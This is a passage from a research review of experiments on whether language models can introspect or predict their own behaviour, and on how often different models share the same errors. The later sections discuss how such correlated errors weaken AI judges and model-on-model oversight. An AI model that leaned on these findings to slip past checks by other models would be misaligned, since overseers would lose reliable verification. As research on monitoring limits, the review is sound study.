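One result seems to go beyond what Binder and colleagues found. Naphade's team asked GPT-5.2 what probability it would give each side of a moral dilemma after reasoning step by step. Its forecasts were closer to its eventual conclusions than its immediate answers were, which suggests that a model can sometimes anticipate the outcome of a long response. But being told that careful reasoning would follow might have made GPT-5.2 answer more cautiously, which could have brought its forecasts closer to its conclusions even if it didn't know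 what it would say. The comparison didn't include another model's forecasts of GPT-5.2's conclusions, which could have helped rule this out.

The team also showed how self-prediction might arise from ordinary training. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to begin its answer to each of 500 questions with a word randomly assigned from a list of 50. The model also became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?" for those questions, although it was never trained to make that prediction. It had apparently learned to associate each question with a word, and could use that association both to answer the question and to predict its first word. A model could do this without examining its own internal states.

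### A broader test finds no advantage

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B explained a function called randomNum(max, min) and said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9. The correct range is 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b". A model that understood its own behaviour should be able to predict that renaming the inputs would change its answer.

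Karvonen and colleagues used an AI agent to find thousands of such cases, mostly in prompts from real users, and to test edits to the prompts. They showed each model one of its own responses and a claim that a certain edit would change its behaviour, then asked whether the claim was true. True claims described edits that had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, while false claims described edits that had changed it by no more than 15.

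The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then on the same number about Llama. Training made each model much better at predicting itself, but the other model predicted it at least as well. The trained models roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model that had no special training and saw only the conversation and the claim. The text therefore seems to contain most of the information the trained models were using.

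### Do the tasks explain the split?

The table compares the main results.

| Study | What the test concerned | Outsider | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Properties of short answers | Another model with the same training examples | 13 to 17 points in the Llama and GPT-4o comparison |
| Binder and colleagues | Response to "Are you sure?" | Another model with the same training examples | None |
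| Song and colleagues | Preferences between sentences or words | Close relatives and unrelated models, without training | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | Reasons for yes-or-no decisions | Models from other families that made the same decision | 1.7 to 4.3 points of possible improvement |
| Naphade and colleagues | Words, moral choices, prompts and clues | Other models, without training | Small average advantage |
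| Karvonen and colleagues | Effects of changing a prompt | Another model with the same training examples | None |

Differences between the tasks explain part of the split. Models had the largest advantage in predicting themselves when the answer was short enough to simulate and partly arbitrary, such as which animal comes next in a list. Another model can't easily learn thousands of arbitrary choices from examples. Whether a model gives in to pressure or reacts to a misleading name depends more on general tendencies and on the text, both of which another model can study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions that models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models, which fits this account. Temperature affects the choice of a token only after the network has finished its computation, so simulating an answer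 wouldn't reveal it.

But the type of task can't fully explain the mixed results, because results differ even on similar tasks. In one common test, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer, and ask the model whether its answer would change without it. Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage on this kind of test with GPT-4o and Llama 70B, but Li and colleagues did find one with a different pair of models. Karvonen and colleagues later tested Li's pair of models on a broader set of claims and found no self-advantage.

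Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their results differ from those of Li and colleagues. They suggest that the advantage may depend on details such as the choice of models. Alternatively, a model may have to learn its general tendencies from the training examples before it begins to use any information that an outsider lacks. That would take longer on a varied set of tasks, so a larger dataset might still reveal an advantage.

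Comparing the target with a near twin could help to separate self-access from similarity. Researchers could train both models on the target's short answers, as Binder and colleagues trained Llama and GPT-4o, and compare their forecasts. Equal accuracy overall wouldn't rule out self-simulation, because a twin that simulated its own answer would usually arrive at the target's answer too. Prompts on which the twins answer differently would be more informative, because a model that simulates itself should forecast its own answer rather than its twin's.

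## When a self-report matches an internal state, did the model look inward?

Self-prediction compares one of a model's answers with another. Researchers can also compare a model's report about itself with a measurement of its internals, such as its activations, or with a setting such as its temperature. A match does not by itself show that the model examined itself, because the report and the internal state may both follow from the prompt. If a model reads a glowing film review, its activations will represent the review as positive. It can then correctly report that its internal state is positive just by judging the review.

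Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means the report must depend on something in the model's internal state that the input doesn't reveal. Second-order computation means the report must come from a representation of the model's own state, not only from a representation of what the text is about. A model can simulate itself without meeting this second condition.

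Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate, and its output would depend on the activations themselves. But it would work like a smoke alarm, with nothing in it that represents the activations as the model's own. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They suggest that the evidence would be stronger if a model also used the information for other purposes, such as hedging its answers when its processing had gone wrong.

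### Reporting the temperature

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked one of Google's Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its sampling temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, because the temperature had affected the sentence and the sentence had affected the report.

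Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can say correctly whether they have a fever, but they learned it from the thermometer, as anybody else could have. Song and colleagues would count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

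A repeat of the experiment used four GPT and Gemini models at 21 temperatures and asked for factual, plain or crazy sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after writing a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. Other models, given the prompt and the sentence, judged the temperature as accurately as the model that wrote it, but neither they nor the writer did better than guessing. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a model has privileged access to its temperature, or that an outsider can work it out.

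### Predicting labels derived from activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) designed a test in which the right answers come from a model's own activations. Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". A probe trained to separate acceptable actions from unacceptable ones scored each description from the model's activations, and the researchers divided the descriptions into two groups by score. They then showed the model some descriptions labelled by group and asked it to label new ones. The model did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

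But the model could have told the two groups apart by noticing that one contained kind actions and the other unkind ones. To remove that clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the original moral labels before training the probe. The probe still picked out a definite direction in the activations, so a model with access to its own activations could in principle have learned the new labels. The model's accuracy, however, fell close to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

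A model might fail this test even if it has access to some of its states, because a direction fitted to random labels may have little to do with anything the model normally computes. The other control avoids this difficulty by using labels that Ji-An and colleagues had derived from the top principal component of the activations, which can be found without moral labels. Singh's team trained probes to predict these labels from the lists of numbers that represent the words before the model processes them. The probes did at least as well as the model, so the words alone contained enough information for the task.

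Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment that bears more directly on belief. They gave models prompts that contradicted a fact the models had learned, for instance that according to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* the Infiniti QX was made by Fiat (it was made by Nissan). To measure how strongly each answer was present inside the model, they took its activations at every layer and every step of its response and inserted each one into a separate prompt that began "Sure, I will tell you about". They called the resulting score belief dominance:

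dominance of an answer = (activations that made the model mention it) / (all activations tested).

If a response has five tokens and the model has 80 layers, there are 400 activations to test. If 100 of them make the model mention Nissan, the dominance of "Nissan" is 0.25. The researchers divided the dominance scores into three groups, showed the model 30 labelled examples, and asked it to predict the group for new cases.

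Singh's team compared the models with probes that received only the unprocessed numbers for two names, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat". The probes had no information about the rest of the prompt, including whether it contained a false claim. The table shows the percentage of cases that each predicted correctly.

| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, learned answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, learned answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
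|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46 | 54 | 48 | 42 |
| Probe on the subject and the false answer | 50 | 55 | 57 | 50 |
| Probe on the two answers | 49 | 57 | 55 | 48 |

The comparison favours the probes, which trained on about 450 cases while the model was given only 30. It shows that a score at this level is no evidence of privileged access, since two names are enough to reach it, though it doesn't prove that the models relied on the names. Singh and colleagues suspect that the names help because they indicate how well known the subject is, which affects both what a model remembers and how readily it accepts a correction.

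Ji-An and colleagues had also reported that models could control their activations. When they asked a model to imitate the examples with a certain label, its activations moved in the matching direction. But a model could produce the same effect by writing, say, a kind sentence, without any access to its activations. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, removed this shortcut by having the model write the same sentence every time. They borrowed neurofeedback from neuroscience, where people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score computed from it.

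After each reply, the model received a score from 0 to 100 that a probe had computed from its activations. It had to maximize the score without knowing what it measured. In one version of the sentiment task, the score rose as the activations became more positive, and in another it rose as they became more negative. If the model could find and control the state being scored, its activations should have moved in opposite directions in the two versions over the 50 rounds. In the middle layer, they instead became more positive in both versions, and also when the scores were random.

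Across all models, tasks and layers, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, but every effect was small. Aoki and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the 45. The results are still weak evidence about self-reports, because a model might be able to read a state that it can't change, or might be unable to tell from a score which state to change.

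### Detecting an injected concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the activations directly and left the text alone, so the prompt couldn't give away the answer. Lindsey works at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and ran the main experiment on several of them:

1. He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded its activations, and subtracted its average activations for other words. The remaining numbers represent the concept of bread.
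2. In a new conversation, he explained that he could inject "thoughts" into the model and asked whether it detected one.
3. While the model processed the question and wrote its reply, he added the numbers for bread to its activations in one layer.
4. A second model judged the reply. To count as a success, it had to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the concept correctly, and report the injection before mentioning the concept.

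The order in the last step matters because a model that had already started talking about bread could infer from its own words that something was wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength of injection. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, so its true rate of false alarms is probably below about 3%. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often produced nonsense.

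Lindsey ruled out some simple explanations. Injections did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain its reports. He also checked whether the model reported a thought only because that gave it an opportunity to mention the concept. When the prompt asked it to name a concept whether or not it reported a thought, it still succeeded 18% of the time.

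In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, he made it appear that Opus 4.1 had answered "bread" to a question where that made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. It normally apologised and called the answer an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into its activations before the answer, it more often said the answer was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread after the answer, had no such effect. The model's report about its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier activations.

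Lindsey calls the ability tested in these experiments highly unreliable and notes that models never encounter injected concepts in normal use. He verified only that the model detected and named the concept, and he suspects that its descriptions of how the thought felt are often invented. His definition of introspective awareness, much like Singh's second-order condition, requires the model to have a representation of its own state, and he acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for such a representation. He also suggests that the model may just detect that its activations are unusual for the context.

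### Was the state altered or only unusual?

Lindsey's trials can't separate these two possibilities, because the activations were unusual in exactly the trials where he had altered them. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they altered only the prompt, telling the model at length that it was obsessed with a word and had to bring it up in every response. This should make the model's state unusual without any injection.

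They used open models because outsiders can't access Claude's activations and so can't inject concepts into it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only options were an injected thought and no injection, but they also often reported an injection when only the prompt had changed. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5% of these prompt-only trials, but in only 10.9% of the trials that really had one. A model might reasonably choose "injected thought" as the nearer of two poor descriptions, so the researchers added "prompt manipulation" as a third option. The table shows the percentage of trials in which Llama 3.1 70B chose each option in one version of this test.

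| What the researchers did | Chose "no intervention" | Chose "injected thought" | Chose "prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a concept | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Changed the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Llama reported interference in 78% of the injection trials, but attributed it to an injection in only 52% of those reports. When only the prompt had been changed, it attributed the interference it reported to an injection 38% of the time. This suggests that it mostly detected that something was unusual, and perhaps had a slight ability to tell the cause. Its failure is striking because it could read the manipulated prompt. Singh and colleagues don't conclude that the models lack introspection, and they add that even a perfect score wouldn't have established second-order computation.

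Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found a related weakness. Models could often detect an injection without being able to identify the concept, and they tended to guess common words instead. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model named the concept, so this criticism applies less to his main result. But he also found that models sometimes detected meaningless injections and attributed them to apparently arbitrary words, such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania".

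Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, consider detecting an anomaly a kind of introspection rather than an alternative to it, provided that the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text and asked three models to name the position or answer "none". The models were right in 44 to 66% of injection trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures are for concepts chosen because the models had located them well in earlier trials, and the weakest model wrongly named a position in 37% of trials without an injection.

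Zou and colleagues then looked for the parts of the models that produced the reports, studying attention heads, which move information from one token to another. One group of heads affected whether the model reported a change. Replacing their outputs with those from a run without an injection made the model more likely to answer "none". One or two heads in a later layer affected which position the model named, and redirecting them to a different position often changed the answer to match. The reports therefore depended on identifiable internal steps, but these steps could still belong to a specialised alarm.

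Locating an injection may also be an easy task. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one it was. The model answered correctly in 89.6% of trials, but a simple probe found the altered sentence 99.1% of the time. Even in an untrained network with random weights, a probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. An injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not the network can monitor itself. Success at locating it is therefore poor evidence that the model could report something subtler, such as why it gave an answer.

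### Why changing a state is stronger evidence than a match

Even with these limits, concept injection is a better test than predicting labels. Statisticians distinguish between observing a value and setting it:

P(report | state = v) and P(report | do(state = v)).

The first is the probability of a report when we find the internal state at v. The second is its probability when we set the state to v ourselves and leave the text unchanged. In the film-review example, a positive state and a positive report would normally occur together because both follow from the review. If we changed the state from positive to negative and the report stayed positive, we would know the model had based the report on something else. If a model relies only on the text, its report can easily match its internal state, but the report should not change when we change the state and leave the text the same.

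A model's self-reports can closely match an internal state without depending on it. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report the activation of a single neuron, one unit in the network, as the model processed a particular word. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports closely matched the neuron's natural values. The researchers then set the neuron to new values. For neurons in late layers, the reports now matched only when the word was near the end of the text. The models had learned to estimate the neuron's activation from other information without using the neuron itself, which the researchers call causal bypass.

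To prevent it, they included altered values in the training:

total loss = w · (error on natural values) + (1 − w) · (error on altered values) + β · (change in ordinary predictions),

where w and β set the weight of each part. The last part discourages training from changing how the model handles other text. This fixed most of the bypass without making reports of natural values less accurate. It also helped on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali, where the other information that a model might use to estimate the activation is less dependable. But the models couldn't report on neurons or layers that they hadn't trained on. Tang and colleagues also say that the reports translate a state directly into a number, so they don't demonstrate second-order computation.

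Tang and colleagues require a report to be accurate for both natural and altered values of the internal state. A model that is accurate only for natural values may be producing its reports without using the state, and one that is accurate only for altered values may be detecting anomalies. Lindsey's main experiment shows that Opus 4.1's reports can depend on its activations. Because the experiment tests only altered states, it doesn't show that the model's everyday reports about itself depend on them.

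An intervention can also mislead if it has the same effect as changing the input. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected a representation of the false answer, and the model's predictions of belief dominance shifted as expected. Singh and colleagues point out that if the model had based its predictions on the names in the prompt, injecting one of those names would also have changed the predictions.

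Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for signs that a report and the behaviour it describes have a common cause. They trained Qwen3 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had random, unstated weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report the weights. Early in training, its choices followed the true weights (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported barely matched its choices (0.25). Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports.

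They then trained 32 pairs of models on new characters, starting one model in each pair from the early version and the other from the late version. They estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the models that reported accurately (an average similarity of 0.34, where 1 means identical) than in those that reported inaccurately (0.08). In the accurate group, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate group, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49, so a report could not easily draw on what drove the choice.

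This might eventually help researchers judge self-reports they can't check against behaviour. However, every accurate reporter came from the later version of the model, so longer training may explain some of the similarity. A shared source could also be a stored preference that the model uses for both tasks, without representing itself making a decision.

For reports of beliefs, the second-order condition may matter less than the causal one. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that on some philosophical accounts, people know their beliefs without inspecting them. When someone asks whether we believe that Paris is in France, we think about Paris rather than our own minds. A language model could answer the same way. Its report would not be introspection in the strong sense, but it would still be good evidence of a belief if changing the state that carries the information changed both the report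 and the model's other answers and choices. Lindsey injected single concepts in his experiments and suggests injecting representations of whole statements next.

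## Can a model, or several models, agree on the same mistake?

A model can have a false belief that is stable and fits with its other beliefs. A consistency check that finds such a belief works as a test of belief, but it misleads anyone who uses it to decide which answers to trust.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model gives every time. They recorded the model's default answer to a question, generated by always picking the most probable next token, and then sampled 15 more answers to the same prompt. If all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent. If the default answer was wrong but at least one sample differed from it in meaning, they called the error inconsistent.

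Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about level or became slightly more common. The larger models made fewer mistakes overall but repeated a larger share of them.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could tell wrong answers from correct ones. They built one test set in which all the errors were inconsistent and another in which all were self-consistent, with the same number of errors and correct answers in each. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions.

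| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. The samples behind such an error don't differ in meaning, so their entropy is close to zero, while some correct answers come with a few samples that do differ. Semantic entropy therefore rates these errors as slightly less likely to be wrong than correct answers. The drop in the probes' scores is more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee it. It suggests that a repeated error also resembles a correct answer inside the model.

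A model can give sixteen matching answers without being nearly certain. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens. Suppose an answer is one token long, and the model gives it a probability of 0.8 and a single alternative 0.2. Sampling at this temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them, which raises the first to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. All 15 samples would then match about 40% of the time, compared with 4% at the original probabilities.

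### When is a repeated error a belief?

A person who sincerely believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will say so every time, and a model's repeated errors may also reflect a belief. But the 16 answers can't establish this, because they all come from one prompt, and a model may repeat an answer for reasons unrelated to the subject. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to difficult multiple-choice science questions. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. Shuffling the options showed that part of the agreement on this benchmark came from the options' positions.

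### What a second model can add

Asking a second model might expose mistakes that repeating the question to the first model can't. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They agree on 68% of questions, and 64/68 = 94% of their shared answers are correct. If they share every error, they always agree and are right 80% of the time, so their agreement is no further evidence that an answer is correct.

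Between these extremes,

accuracy when they agree = (0.64 + 0.16ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for errors on exactly the same questions. A correlation of 0.25 gives 89%, which already removes about a third of the benefit of the second model. A correlation of 0.5 gives 86%.

Tan and colleagues were optimistic because they found little overlap between models' errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) likewise proposes pooling answers from several models, so that the others can outvote one that is consistently wrong.

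Other evidence suggests that models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on more than 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

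### Why the measures disagree

The figures of 9.6% and 60% are compatible because they are shares of different sets of questions. Suppose model A makes self-consistent errors on 100 questions, and a stronger model B answers 70 of them correctly. B gives the same wrong answer as A on 18 of the other 30, and does so every time on 10 of those 18. The overlap is 10/100 = 10% by Tan's measure and 18/30 = 60% by Kim's. The 9.6% also comes from a single pair of models, one of them much larger than the other.

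The format of the questions also affects how often models agree on a mistake. Tan and colleagues let models answer in their own words, while a multiple-choice question gives every model the same tempting wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that erred chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

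Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA that covers all the questions, including those that the models get right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option. The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are 80% accurate on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653.

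The table compares three measures for such a pair in four invented cases. In every case, each model puts all its probability on one option.

| How the models err | Correlation of errors | Same wrong answer when both err | CAPA | Accuracy when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with wrong options chosen at random | 0 | 33% | 0 | 98% |
| Independently, but always drawn to the same wrong option | 0 | 100% | 0.08 | 94% |
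| On the same questions, with different wrong options | 1 | 0% | 0.42 | 100% |
| On the same questions, with the same wrong option | 1 | 100% | 1 | 80% |

In the third case, the same questions are hard for the models, but they never give the same false answer, so whenever they agree, they are correct. CAPA or the correlation can therefore be high even when the models share no false belief. Kim's measure comes closer to detecting a shared false belief, but by itself it doesn't show how often both models err.

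Despite that caution, the trend Goel and colleagues found is worrying. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. CAPA was higher in the more capable groups, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the increase. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when the analysis accounted for shared developers and designs.

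Shared errors are common among much newer models as well. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation into an effective number of judges:

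effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ).

Together, these three judges provide only as much independent information as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 judges with unrelated errors. Using models from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers, since accurate judges would all appear wrong on the same mislabelled pairs.

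Correlations between forecasting errors need even more care, because errors can be correlated even if none of the forecasts was a mistake. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose two forecasters put the probability of an event at 0.8 and 0.7. If it happens, their errors are −0.2 and −0.3, and if it doesn't, they are 0.8 and 0.7. The errors rise and fall together because both forecasts are compared with the same outcome.

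Correlations between pairs also don't show how often all the models in a group fail together. Three models could each be wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two. All three might be wrong on a quarter of the questions, with exactly one wrong on each of the rest. With the same error rates and pairwise correlations, all three might instead be right on a quarter of the questions, with exactly two wrong on each of the rest, so that they never all fail together.

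*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, and all of them were wrong on 5.2% of the problems. A statistical model fitted to every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% is uncertain because it represents only 17 problems, and the models may have given different wrong answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which is optimistic about consensus on reasoning problems, uses a narrower quantity, the probability that every model gives the same wrong answer, called the shared-error floor. Checking whether those models agree cannot detect such an error.

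### Reading a second model's activations

Tan and colleagues found a way to use a second model without asking for its answer. They gave it the question and the first model's answer, recorded its activations, and trained a probe to predict from them whether the answer was wrong. Their cross-model probe combines this prediction with one from a probe of the first model:

error score = (1 − λ) · (first model's probe) + λ · (second model's probe).

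The weight λ was the value that worked best on separate validation data. Adding the second model raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for the self-consistent errors of Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. It also helped with the other three models tested.

Much of this gain may come from using a better model rather than a different one. When Qwen2.5 7B made the errors, its own probe scored 0.825, while a probe of the larger Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.869. The best weight for the larger model was 1, so the combined score used only that model's probe. There is some evidence that using a different model also helps. A probe of Llama 3.2 3B alone scored 0.813, slightly worse than Qwen 7B's own, but combining the two raised the score to 0.845.

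In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested whether probes of different models fail independently. They paired up 15 models and measured false agreement, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. It was 13.3% for the models' answers and 9.1% for one kind of probe. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers (0.28 and 0.25), so the probes did better because of greater accuracy rather than greater independence.

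Their formula separates these two influences:

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each probe accepts. If both are 20%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. In the experiments, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe it rose slightly.

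Adding a logical check exposes only some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues also tested claims together with their opposites, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". Two models that accept both claims must share an error, but the check can't distinguish two models that accept the false claim and reject the true one from two that answer both correctly. After the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer "yes", contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the models' shared errors, depending on the dataset.

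### Does a model encode more about its own mistakes?

A model's activations might contain information about its own errors that another model's activations lack. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a target model would answer correctly. Some probes used the target's own activations, and others used those of a different model of similar size. If the target's own activations gave better predictions, the target would have a kind of privileged access, although researchers would be reading the information with a probe and the model wouldn't be reporting it.

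On the full sets of questions, the targets' own activations had no consistent advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. A probe of another model could therefore do well by detecting whether that model would succeed.

Ashuach and colleagues then scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The target's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics. The factual advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with each model having its own gaps in memory. Whether a model can solve a mathematics problem may depend more on the problem itself, which is available to any model.

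The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret because the selected questions are exactly those on which the other model's success means that the target failed. A probe that had learned to rely on signs of the other model's success would be misled on every one, which would exaggerate the advantage. Even so, the result is a reason to use both models' activations on factual questions, as the cross-model probe does.

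### Consistent concepts and clinical mistakes

A model may also apply a concept consistently and still misapply it. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (June 2026), Mancoridis and Hitzig measured generator-evaluator consistency, which is how often a model's judgement of its own output matches the instruction it followed to produce it. In one test, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the new question. They ran 12 such tests on ten models with 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and heart attack, and adjusted the scores for chance.

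The researchers compared these scores with how often each model reproduced mistakes from a physician-validated collection. The more consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes, even after accounting for accuracy on standard medical questions. A model that scored 0.1 higher on consistency had about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake (p = 0.036).

The link held only when comparing models with each other. Within a single model, the concepts it applied more consistently were not the ones on which it made more mistakes (p = 0.66). The finding therefore depends on comparing ten models, which may differ in many other ways. Leaving out one test, about answers supported by incomplete reasoning, weakened the link considerably.

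A general tendency to approve could explain part of the result. A model that approves whatever it has just written will score well on many of the consistency tests, and may also accept medical advice that leaves out a safety warning. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept. If the tendency is the main cause of a high consistency score, the score is weak evidence that a model has a stable understanding of the concept, whether right or wrong.

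### Why the same mistake comes back

Tan and colleagues suspected that repeated errors come from common misconceptions in the training text, or from biases that later training introduces, but they didn't test either idea. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) also attributes errors that survive a change of prompt to misconceptions, myths or partial knowledge learned from training data. Slocum and colleagues' retraining experiments show that false text can cause such errors, but they used 40,000 documents about one false fact, which is much more exposure than most misconceptions get in ordinary training.

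Repeated errors can also come from training text that contains no false statements. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and trained small models on true descriptions of some of them. They varied how strongly a person's surname predicted other details, such as birthplace. When the link was strong, the models confidently used surnames to guess the details of people who weren't in the training text. Methods for detecting errors, including probes, worked much less well on these models. Training the models to say "I don't know" also became less effective, and increasing their size to 1 billion parameters didn't solve the problem.

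Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, including GPT-5, but couldn't control the cause. Answers were more consistent when the names in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. A model that guesses this way may reasonably believe, for instance, that people with a certain surname usually come from Russia, but have no information about the particular person. Its answer about that person would still be stable.

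Written reasoning is another cause that researchers have tested. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning first, so the weights stayed the same. The experiment measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

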